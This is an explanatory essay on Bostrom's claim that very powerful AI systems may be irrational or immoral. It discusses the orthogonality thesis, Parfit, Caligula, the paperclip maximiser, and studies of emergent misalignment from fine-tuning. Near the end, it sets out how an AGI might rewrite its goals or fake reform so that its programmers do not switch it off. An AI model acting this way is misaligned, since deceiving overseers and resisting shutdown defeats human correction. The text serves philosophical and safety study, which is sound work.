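# Powerful but normatively deficient cognitive systems: why influence on the world does not require rational or moral soundness

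## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A cognitive system is anything that takes in information and uses it to choose what to do, such as a person, an animal, a computer program or, on some views, a company. People judge such systems by standards of rationality and morality, and also by how much they can accomplish. A system can rate poorly on one assessment and highly on the other. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warned that when we ask whether a system behaves prudently or justifiably, we should not overlook the possibility of systems that "fail to satisfy substantial normative criteria but which are nevertheless very powerful" and so have a strong influence on the world.

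Bostrom's paper is about what highly capable AI systems would want and do. He gives the warning in one sentence at the end of section 1.2. He needed it because of the vocabulary he had just discussed.

### "Intelligence" in place of "rationality"

Bostrom argues that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. He avoids calling this intelligence "rationality" because some philosophers consider certain desires irrational however skilfully someone pursues them. His example, from Derek Parfit, is a man who does not care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, illustrates the difference in usage with a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Philosophers sometimes call this person irrational. Economists generally do not judge the desire, and they consider the person as rational as anyone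 else if his preferences are consistent and he acts on them.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", in the service of whatever ends a system has. This is close to the economists' notion of rationality, but it also requires competence. Someone who wants to count blades of grass and has perfectly ordered preferences, but can never find a lawn, would be rational in the economists' sense without being intelligent in Bostrom's.

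Bostrom made this choice because he was trying to work out what different kinds of systems would do, and judging their conduct does little to help with that. A bank that wants to know whether a thief will get into its vault has to ask about his tools, his plan and his nerve. It may also need to know whether he believes theft is wrong, since that belief might stop him. Whether theft really is wrong can affect the outcome only through something in the thief. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of Bostrom's position, Armstrong goes further and says that even "intelligence" has too many connotations, so he would prefer "efficiency". He is concerned with whether an agent can achieve its goals across a wide range of situations, whatever goes on inside it.

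Some critics doubt that so thin a notion of intelligence can support the arguments about AI risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its proponents mean general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, when they predict that machines will escape human control, but instrumental intelligence when they add that intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. They think a machine with the general's breadth would also be able to examine its own goals. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related objection, identifying three senses of "intelligence" in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

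Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that he can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. On that view, the breadth of general intelligence is also instrumental, and the argument needs only one sense of "intelligence". The dispute matters a great deal for whether a superintelligence would revise its aims, but less for the question of power, because Müller and Cannon grant that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

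### The orthogonality thesis and the wider claim

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in this sense in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with "more or less any final ...". A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else, as most people pursue money. Armstrong offers a rough test for whether a system has a goal at all, which is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By this test, a system that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals.

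"Orthogonal" is a term from geometry. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point describes an agent that could exist. He includes the words "more or less" to allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, for example because it needs twenty years to check what its goal is.

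The orthogonality thesis concerns final goals, and its typical example is a machine with strange goals and excellent reasoning. The claim about powerful but deficient systems is broader because it also covers machines whose reasoning is flawed. Bostrom allows for such machines in a parenthetical remark that an agent could be extremely intelligent, even superintelligent, without full instrumental rationality in every domain. He gives no argument or example. A plausible example would be a system that designs excellent engines but negotiates badly.

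Holes of this sort are normative failures in their own right. Decision theory, the formal account of instrumental rationality, tells an agent to choose the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,u(o),$$

where $u(o)$ is the value that the agent puts on an outcome $o$ and $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of that outcome if the agent does $a$. As Müller and Cannon point out, this is a theory of how people should decide. People often decide otherwise, so it has little use for predicting them. Bostrom's preference for prediction over grading therefore does not get rid of norms altogether. Forecasting a system's behaviour from its goals works to the extent that the system meets the standard of instrumental rationality, and the parenthesis concedes that even a superintelligence may meet it only in places.

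The wider claim is also about power, which intelligence does not guarantee. A brilliant planner in a locked cell may have less effect on the world than a mediocre one who commands an army. The claim could also be true even if the thesis is false. If high intelligence always brought good aims, powerful systems could still have false beliefs or contradictory preferences.

### Power and normative standards

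Power is the capacity to bring about large changes in the world. It is measured by the size of those changes, regardless of how good the reasons behind them are.

Other definitions of power and intelligence would change the claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a mathematical model by Alexander Turner and colleagues in which power is, roughly, an agent's ability to achieve valuable states in the future. Müller and Cannon quote a popular definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Under these definitions, "intelligent systems are powerful" is close to a truism. A system with muddled goals would also hardly count as powerful, however much it did, because it is unclear what achieving its goals would amount to. Measuring power by a system's effects avoids both results.

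However, measuring power by its effects does not distinguish bringing about an intended result from merely causing damage. A drunk driver who overturns a fuel tanker can close a motorway for a day without getting anything he wanted, but this does not show that he could build one. Breaking things usually takes less competence than building them, so a foolish system doing great harm is weaker evidence than it seems that foolish systems can carry out ambitious projects.

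A normative standard is any standard by which a system's aims, beliefs, choices or conduct count as rational or irrational, right or wrong. Bostrom mentions prudential rationality and moral justification. His adjective "substantial" excludes trivial lapses, such as a mathematician forgetting her umbrella. The claim does not require agreement on which standards are correct. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can still ask whether a system that violates the moral standards most people hold might become powerful.

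### Ways of falling short

A single system can fall short in at least four ways.

| Way of falling short | What is wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Condemned aims | The system pursues something that reason or morality condemns | An addict works out, with great resourcefulness, how to rob his own mother for the next dose |
| Moral knowledge without motivation | The system grasps what is right and does not act on it | A landlord agrees that the deposit belongs to the tenant, and keeps it |
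| Inconsistent preferences | The system's choices work against one another | A chief executive freezes hiring in March, doubles it in April and freezes it again in May |
| False beliefs | The system has a wrong picture of the world | A sailor who thinks that the stars circle the earth steers by them and reaches port |

The example of the addict comes from Häggström, who calls such a person one of the best human approximations to the single-mindedness of a machine with one goal. The categories overlap in this case, since many addicts know that they are doing wrong, and some resolve every morning to quit.

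The landlord has what philosophers traditionally call weakness of will. Müller and Cannon consider this as a way to rescue the argument for AI risk, but they doubt whether real moral insight is possible without any motivation. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* separated the two well before 2012. It says that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, and it leaves the designers to specify its original motivations.

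Danaher's post takes two positions on whether an agent needs true beliefs to get what it wants. He first presumes that skill at getting what one wants must include an ability to form reasonably true beliefs, because nobody can reliably manipulate a world they misunderstand. Later he allows that an agent might succeed without them. Each position seems right for different beliefs. For example, a sailor can navigate by the stars with a false theory of why they move, provided he correctly predicts where they will be at a given time.

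Collective processes are a separate case, because there may be no single reasoner whose aims or beliefs anyone could assess. In a bank run, each depositor hears a rumour and withdraws money, which is sensible if the others are doing the same, and together they destroy a bank that none of them wanted to destroy. Armstrong is willing to treat committees, institutions and corporations as agents when they act like agents. A bank run does not, and calling it a cognitive system would stretch the term. Bostrom's more neutral name for a cognitive system, "optimization process", could cover some collective processes, since he has in mind something so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. The name fits processes that sift and select, such as markets, better than it fits panics.

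### Possible, actual or likely

People who argue about the claim often have different versions of it in mind. The possibility claim is that a powerful and normatively deficient system is conceivable. The existence claim is that such systems exist or have existed. The likelihood claim is that advanced AI will probably be one. A coherent description is enough to support the possibility claim, and one solid case is enough for the existence claim. The likelihood claim is much harder to support because it depends on how developers build AI systems and how those systems turn out.

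Bostrom's sentence is only a claim about possibility. In its footnote, he adds that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal need not be easy in practice. But he also remarks in the same paper that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That remark is about engineering, and it comes closer to a claim about which AIs are likely.

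In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, the AI researcher Goertzel (2015) complains that writers in this tradition present arguments that something is possible as though they showed it was likely. He singles out the phrase "in principle", noting that thermodynamics in principle allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, and nobody worries about that. As he sets out the argument for catastrophe, its central premise is that it is "[possible/highly probable]" that the powerful AI systems humans create will be indifferent to humans. He accepts "possible" but disputes an argument he had heard for "highly probable", that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost surely not care about us. He answers that a mind which humans engineer and teach is not a random draw. He also accuses Bostrom of insinuation for titling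 a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" when the chapter shows only that nobody can rule doom out.

The complaint is fair, but it refutes only one bad argument for the likelihood claim and does not affect the possibility claim. It also does not show that the systems humans engineer and teach will turn out well, and Goertzel concedes that an AI could still learn the wrong lessons.

Thorstad finds a similar gap in a related thesis of Bostrom's, that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same useful means, including power. Even if power would help with many goals, it does not follow that many agents will seek it, and the claim that they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because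 he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating evidence that something is unlikely as proof that it is impossible. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) compares modern language models with the machines of science fiction, finds that the models side with humans rather than with the machines, and concludes that its data appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis. The behaviour of current models is evidence about what developers are likely to produce, but it cannot settle what could exist in principle.

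Some of the disagreement about the thesis comes from how people read it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the story of an AI that turns the earth into paperclips as highly unrealistic because the story assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean only that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goals. A strong correlation between intelligence and good values would contradict the first reading but be compatible with the second. Armstrong favors the weaker reading, writing that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals.

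The warning contradicts the common reassurance that a system which reasons well and talks sensibly would surely not do something so senseless. Thorstad gives a current version of this reassurance. He told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research. He got a refusal with the correct moral reasons.

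## Skilled pursuit of aims that reason or morality condemns

Thorstad described to GPT-4o a machine whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. Such a machine would be dangerous only if it planned well. Looking at the parts of a planner shows why good planning might not correct a bad aim.

### The parts of a planner

A simple planner has a model of the world, which predicts what each action would lead to, a valuation, which gives every outcome a number, and a search procedure, which looks for the action with the best expected result. It chooses

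$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,u(o),$$

that is, the action with the highest expected utility. The model supplies the probabilities $P(o\mid a)$ and the valuation supplies the values $u(o)$. If an engineer swaps the valuation for a monstrous one, the predictions stay as accurate and the search as thorough as they were.

Armstrong considers the orthogonality thesis trivially true for an AI with this design, whose programmers write the utility function themselves. But neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no separate utility function to swap out, so he looks for other arguments to cover them.

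### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

In the best-known philosophical case, which Bostrom borrowed from Parfit, a man cares equally about pleasure and pain in every part of his future except future Tuesdays. Suppose that on Sunday he has a bad tooth. A surgeon could pull it on Tuesday without anaesthetic, a dentist could pull it on Wednesday with an anaesthetic that occasionally wears off early, or the man could leave it alone and risk an abscess at the end of the week.

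| Plan | Predicted result | Expected value to an ordinary patient | Expected value to Parfit's man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon on Tuesday | 80 units of pain on Tuesday, none afterwards | −80 | 0 |
| Dentist on Wednesday | 90% chance of 2 units on Wednesday, 10% chance of 10 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Leave it alone | 50% chance of no pain, 50% chance of 60 units on Friday | −30 | −30 |

An ordinary patient counts every unit of pain as minus one, so he goes to the dentist on Wednesday. Parfit's man counts pain the same way, except that he counts Tuesday's pain as zero, so he books a surgeon for Tuesday. The two men agree about what each plan would lead to, and both reject leaving the tooth untreated. The Tuesday plan may take more skill, because Parfit's man has to find a willing surgeon. He also asks for the first appointment of the morning so that any soreness can fade before Wednesday, when he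 would mind it.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that some desires are irrational in themselves. He holds that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. His example is someone who simply wants to be in great pain at some future time, and who knows that he will hate it and get nothing out of it. Parfit is arguing against David Hume, who thought that reasoning deals only with beliefs, and that a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief. Parfit replies that people have reasons for acting as well as for believing.

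A follower of Hume might say that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would have such a desire. Parfit answers that if this is true by definition, the definition of clear thinking already condemns the desire. If it is a factual prediction, it is hard to know whether it is true. The hope that a very intelligent machine would recognize a bad aim as bad is a prediction of the same kind.

Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies to her. Street distinguishes two versions of the story. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he wants to escape the surgeon. His earlier self has to prevent this, perhaps by paying a non-refundable deposit and getting a strong friend to drive the car. This does put him at a disadvantage, as inconsistent preferences often do.

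In the other version, Street's character Indy stays indifferent on Tuesdays too. He feels detached from pain on those days, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. He hardly suffers, so his choice begins to look sensible.

According to the reply, Indy does not really care which day it is. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. A better test would have him choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday, in a machine that makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he minds suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as before.

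The reply is probably right about the man Parfit had in mind, although its last step is an intuition that a determined follower of Hume need not share. Nobody in this dispute doubts that the man can read a calendar and book a surgeon. Bostrom therefore takes no side, saying that the man could have impeccable instrumental rationality even if he lacks some sensitivity to "objective reason".

### Caligula and the paperclip maximiser

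Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer, and whose beliefs and desires fit together perfectly. Gibbard raised the case in discussing Christine Korsgaard's attempt to derive morality from the demands of consistency. It suggests that a person can be consistent and still be cruel, so anyone who condemns Caligula needs a reason other than inconsistency.

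Street, a constructivist, goes further and holds that a person's reasons follow from that person's own values. Critics object that on this view Caligula has a reason to torture people for fun. A commenter on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) reports part of her answer, which separates moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. Torture could then be immoral even though Caligula, all things considered, has no reason to stop. The commenter is not fully satisfied, because it seems to him that Caligula would not be morally good, regardless of anyone's attitudes.

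Whichever of them is right, Caligula is no worse at torture. He has to understand what hurts people and keep the palace running. His aim is harder to achieve because people resist someone who wants to torture them. Officers of the real Caligula's guard killed him after less than four years in power. An ideally coherent Caligula with good foresight would allow for this, perhaps by paying the guard well and choosing victims without powerful friends. So his aim may restrict which plans work, but it does not make him worse at finding plans that do.

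Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in all the space and time its actions could ever affect. It would take apart anything it could use as material, including people, without hating them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, ask what you could say if the AI gave you a chance to plead for your life. If it was about to kill you because of an error in its mathematics, you could point out the error. Otherwise you would have to convince it that sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips.

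The goal of filling the universe with paperclips is irrational by Parfit's standard if it is in no respect worth wanting. Bostrom can accept this. Some critics say that such a goal could hardly be a sign of intelligence. Even if "intelligent" is the wrong word for a machine with this goal, that is no reason to expect it to be less effective at making paperclips.

### Whether real minds could work this way

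In each of these cases, a philosopher stipulates that the agent plans well. The descriptions seem to make sense, but they do not show how a mind could be like that. Bostrom and Armstrong argue that one could.

Bostrom begins with Hume's view that a belief, even the belief that something is good, cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If this view, known as the Humean theory of motivation, is true, a machine could learn a great deal about what is good without coming to want it. Many philosophers reject the theory, but Bostrom describes three ways his thesis could survive without it.

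- An agent might have beliefs that pull it towards the good, and also a standing desire strong enough to override them. For example, a man may feel moved by the belief that he ought to visit his sister in hospital, and stay at home because hospitals terrify him.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. A machine could excel at engineering and forecasting without ever forming a view about what is worthwhile.
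- Engineers might build an optimiser so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires, in which case a theory about how beliefs motivate would not apply to it.

The overriding desire seems the most secure of these, since people act on such desires every day. It is less clear that a machine that deals with humans could avoid the motivating beliefs, because predicting people requires many beliefs about what they value. Bostrom could answer that knowing what people value differs from believing that it is valuable. The alien optimiser adds little as an argument, because Bostrom stipulates that someone could build it to pursue any given goal, which is what a critic of the thesis doubts.

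Armstrong avoids theories of motivation and starts with AIXI, an idealised agent defined mathematically as the best possible maximiser of any given reward signal. AIXI would pursue paperclips or cures for patients, depending on which the signal rewarded. It is uncomputable, so no computer can run it, and computable approximations need enormous amounts of computing power.

To get from there to agents that could physically exist, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent some goal $G$ and the job of designing a machine that will pursue $G$ within the physical limits of our universe. The machine could exist even though the super-agent that designed it could not.

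Armstrong in effect lists what someone must believe to claim that there is a feasible goal $G$ that no efficient machine could have. They must believe that a human society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem could not design such a machine, and that neither reinforcement learning nor evolutionary pressure could produce one. They must also believe that a rich society that badly wanted to achieve $G$ could not do so by its own efforts, which Armstrong says seems to contradict everything we know about human nature.

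People in a society might work towards $G$ only because someone had threatened them, in which case $G$ would be a means to survival, not a final goal. But their success would still show that the skills needed to achieve $G$ do not depend on caring about it for its own sake. This may matter more to the question of power than whether $G$ was their final goal.

Armstrong claims to have made the thesis more likely, but not to have proved it, for machines that people could actually build. One of his arguments is that human motives vary enormously, and if people can build a human-level AI, they could presumably give it any goal that some human has had. He also lists eminent scientists and mathematicians with very different ethics, among them Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs to strangers, and Shirō Ishii, the army doctor who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners.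 Ishii used his scientific training, organisational skill and command of a large institution to carry out an atrocity. However, a hand-picked list cannot show that intelligence and ethics are unrelated in general.

### Machines that training turned the wrong way

An accident at OpenAI gave an early example in a machine. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes an attempt to train a language model to write the kind of text people prefer. People compared samples of text, and a second network, called a reward model, learned to predict their preferences. The training then pushed the language model towards text that the reward model scored highly. To stop it from drifting into gibberish, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from ordinary language, known as a KL penalty. Roughly speaking, the training was supposed to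 maximise

$$r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $r$ is the predicted preference and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The training therefore maximised $-r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which reversed the aim but kept the model close to natural language. The researchers had told their human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon produced only such text, even when it was given an innocent opening to continue. The researchers, who describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

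This is the planner formula with a minus sign in front of $u$, except that the sign was in the training signal rather than in a separate part of the finished model. The evidence is old and comes from a weak system. Fluent text is the only sign that the model kept its abilities, and a model that writes obscene text whatever the prompt has almost no power. But the same training method that improved the text made it worse once the sign changed.

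Bad data can have a similar effect without any bug. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers further trained a modern reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single subject area, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as the better one. This inverted the reward model's preferences in seven areas that the training had not covered. In language-model training, a reward model is the nearest thing to a valuation that someone could swap, and any model later trained on its scores would learn from the inverted ones.

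Language models also change in this way. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, continuing its training on a narrow set of examples of insecure code. When users then asked about things other than programming, the model told some of them to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow data.

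The usual way to measure it tries to separate harmful answers from incoherent ones. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Misalignment rates vary widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the misaligned rate from 0 to 40.7%. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 27.7% of a fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, and its mean coherence was 85.9. The researchers identify a small set of directions in the model's internal activity with a persona. When they repeated the fine-tuning while removing these directions, the misaligned rate fell to zero and mean coherence rose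 to 96.3. Removing random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to an untouched model made it broadly misaligned.

This looks somewhat like changing a valuation and leaving the rest of the planner alone, but the difference in coherence suggests that the harmful version was also a little worse at giving clear answers. Domingues and colleagues measured the costs more widely. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and tested them on 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out questions from the same domain as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour they calculated

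$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ is the rate afterwards. A value of 0 means no change and a value of 1 means the worst possible rate. They also tested science knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions.

| Model | Average shift towards misalignment | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
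|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Most of the models whose behaviour clearly worsened did about as well on the tests as before. Ministral-3-14B changed most but also lost ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. But six of the eight models gave coherent answers noticeably less often. As a check, for the twelve datasets where it was possible, Domingues and colleagues trained the same models on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. This produced almost no shift, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the bad behaviour.

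The effect is also less dependable than early reports suggested. The most resistant model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method applies to less of its unusual architecture. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original method, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions across the models Domingues and colleagues tested, although it increased discrimination. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied, and that it may partly reflect superficial features of the datasets and choices in the evaluation.

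Even where the effect is real, these models fall well short of Caligula. A model that gives cruel answers to a quarter of the questions and decent answers to the rest is not pursuing cruelty as a final goal, and telling someone to electrocute himself takes no planning. The experiments do show that training can make a model's conduct much worse with little loss of measured ability, which is a reason to doubt that ability ensures good conduct. But none of them shows a machine carrying out a long and difficult plan for an end that reason or morality condemns.

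### The objection that agency brings its own norms

Some philosophers deny that a coherent Caligula is possible, or at least that he could be an agent in good order. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivisim Support?* (2016) defines constitutivism about morality as the view that moral reasons or norms follow from the nature of agency, and cites Korsgaard's work as an example. For Korsgaard, to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, and moral principles are among the standards for doing this well. She compares a bad action to a badly built house. Alan Gewirth argues more directly that every agent needs freedom and well-being to act at all, so it must claim a right to them, and consistency requires it to grant the same right to every other agent. Armstrong mentions that András Kornai takes this argument as a starting point for work on the morality of AI.

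Even if Korsgaard is right that agents are bound by certain standards simply because they are agents, showing that an agent violates those standards does not show that anything will stop it. A badly built house can still stand and be used for crime. A constitutivist could say instead that whatever violates the standards is not an agent at all, but the paperclip maximiser could still turn people into paperclips, whether or not it counts as an agent.

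Constitutivism bears on power only if planning breaks down in anyone who ignores the norms. This is plausible for norms such as taking the necessary means to one's ends, since someone who never does so will get very little done, but it is much less plausible for respecting other people's freedom. Armstrong points out that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the explosion because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. A constitutivist will say that the trigger does not reason, but would still have to explain how better reasoning about targets would lead the bomb to care about the people there.

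### The objection that intelligence needs human values

Critics of Bostrom also raise an objection from psychology. Researchers in embodied cognition have found evidence that human thought depends on the body and on emotion, and that even abstract concepts draw on physical experience. The critics conclude that there is no good reason to believe in a pure rationality that could be attached to any goal. They also doubt that a machine could be superintelligent yet lack the common sense to see that nobody wants the earth turned into paperclips.

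The evidence that intelligence depends on a body, emotions and common sense comes from humans, and it may not apply to minds that work in other ways. Chess programs, for example, play well without bodies. Even for humans, the evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the critics want, because cruel people also have bodies, emotions and common sense. A machine that makes paperclips might also fully understand that nobody wants them and keep making them.

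Francis Heylighen gives a more technical version in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He thinks that values are what make intelligence possible, because they tell an agent what to ignore. A chess player who has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces

$$30^{60}\approx 4\times10^{88}$$

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. Philosophers and AI researchers call the difficulty of finding the relevant ones the frame problem. Living creatures cope with it because evolution has given them many separate drives and aversions, such as hunger, fear and disgust, that direct their attention before any calculation begins.

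Heylighen argues that an agent with one rigid goal would have no such guidance. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. Language models avoid the problem by producing plausible continuations of a text. Human values have shaped the texts they learn from, so he thinks knowledge and values are not separate in them. He says a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest feeding it human flesh.

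Heylighen is right that no planner can examine every possibility, and the formula at the start of this section is an ideal that real systems only approximate. But his chess example is evidence against his argument. Chess programs, which are built only to win, have beaten the best human players for decades without examining every sequence. They use rules of thumb or learned judgements to select which moves to examine. Heylighen might call these judgements values, but they have nothing to do with kindness. A burglar makes the same kind of judgement when he notices an unlocked window and ignores the paintwork.

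As Heylighen says, a system with a single obsession may well be clumsier than one with many competing concerns in a world more open than chess. This makes the paperclip maximiser less realistic, but it doesn't apply to Ishii, who had the ordinary range of human drives. Heylighen's account of language models also mainly describes their default behaviour, and the fine-tuning experiments show that a modest amount of further training can change that default.

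### Goals that an agent would give up

Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent normally has a reason to protect its goals, which addresses the remaining objection that it might not keep a bizarre one. This leaves aside goals that defeat themselves, such as wanting to be stupid, which Armstrong excludes, as the previous section explained. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to thumbtacks will judge the switch by how many paperclips result, because that is its only standard, so it will usually stay with paperclips.

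Bostrom lists some exceptions. An agent may want to have different goals, as a person may want to become more compassionate. It may simplify a goal that takes up too much memory. And it may change its goals because other agents can see them and will treat it better or worse accordingly. Miller and colleagues develop this last possibility. An agent with valuation $u$ should adopt a new valuation $u'$ if

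$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid\text{adopt }u']>\mathbb{E}[u\mid\text{keep }u],$$

which means that it expects the change to turn out better by its old standard.

In one example, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a human's, promises a woman called Alice a reward for cooperating. Once she has cooperated, it will have no reason to give her the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses. If the machine can visibly alter itself so that it hates breaking promises, Alice will cooperate and both will be better off. In a longer example, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers are likely to switch it off, so it rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips.

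Miller and colleagues present this as a counterexample to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept a weak form, on which almost every combination is possible in some environment. This limits the thesis but is only modestly reassuring. The changes that help in bargaining need not be moral ones, and an agent might instead acquire a taste for revenge to make its threats believable. They also say the full thesis applies where one agent is by far the most powerful, since that agent does not have to worry about how others treat it.

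The argument also requires that other agents can at least partly see what the machine's goals are. Otherwise, a paperclip maximiser could get the same treatment by pretending to have changed, without giving up any paperclips.

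## Moral knowledge that does not govern action

A paperclip maximiser could pass as reformed only if it knew what a reformed machine would say and do. This requires moral competence, the ability to understand, predict and explain moral judgements. Some philosophers doubt that a machine could have this knowledge and keep its old aim, because they think anyone who really understood why it is wrong to turn people into paperclips would no longer want to do it.

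### The argument that a very intelligent system would be good

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises.

1. Some moral claims are true, independently of what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would discover these truths.
3. Whoever grasps that an act is right is thereby motivated, to some degree, to do it.
4. In a sufficiently intelligent system, this motive prevails over every other.

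It follows that a sufficiently intelligent system would do what is right.

Premise 1 is moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) divides the view's opponents into two camps. Non-cognitivists think "slavery is wrong" expresses an attitude and does not report a fact. Error theorists think it is a claim about moral facts, but that there are no such facts, just as there are no unicorns.

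Premise 3 is moral internalism. Externalists reject it and hold that a moral judgement motivates people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as sympathy for others or a wish to be moral.

Häggström calls a similar combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". His version of internalism compels the agent to act, so it includes premise 4. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks it would be irrational to give it no chance of being true. In his view, that chance makes catastrophe from AI less probable but does not rule it out.

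*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists. The argument needs both views, and most specialists do not accept both, though a survey cannot show which view is true.

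The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues more modestly that intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including moral ones, and that these beliefs constrain what an agent finally pursues, so a superintelligence would probably be moral. One reader objected that these are tendencies of unknown strength and do not justify "probably". If 70% of highly intelligent systems found the moral truth, 70% of those wanted to act on it, and that desire prevailed in 70% of those, only about a third would be moral.

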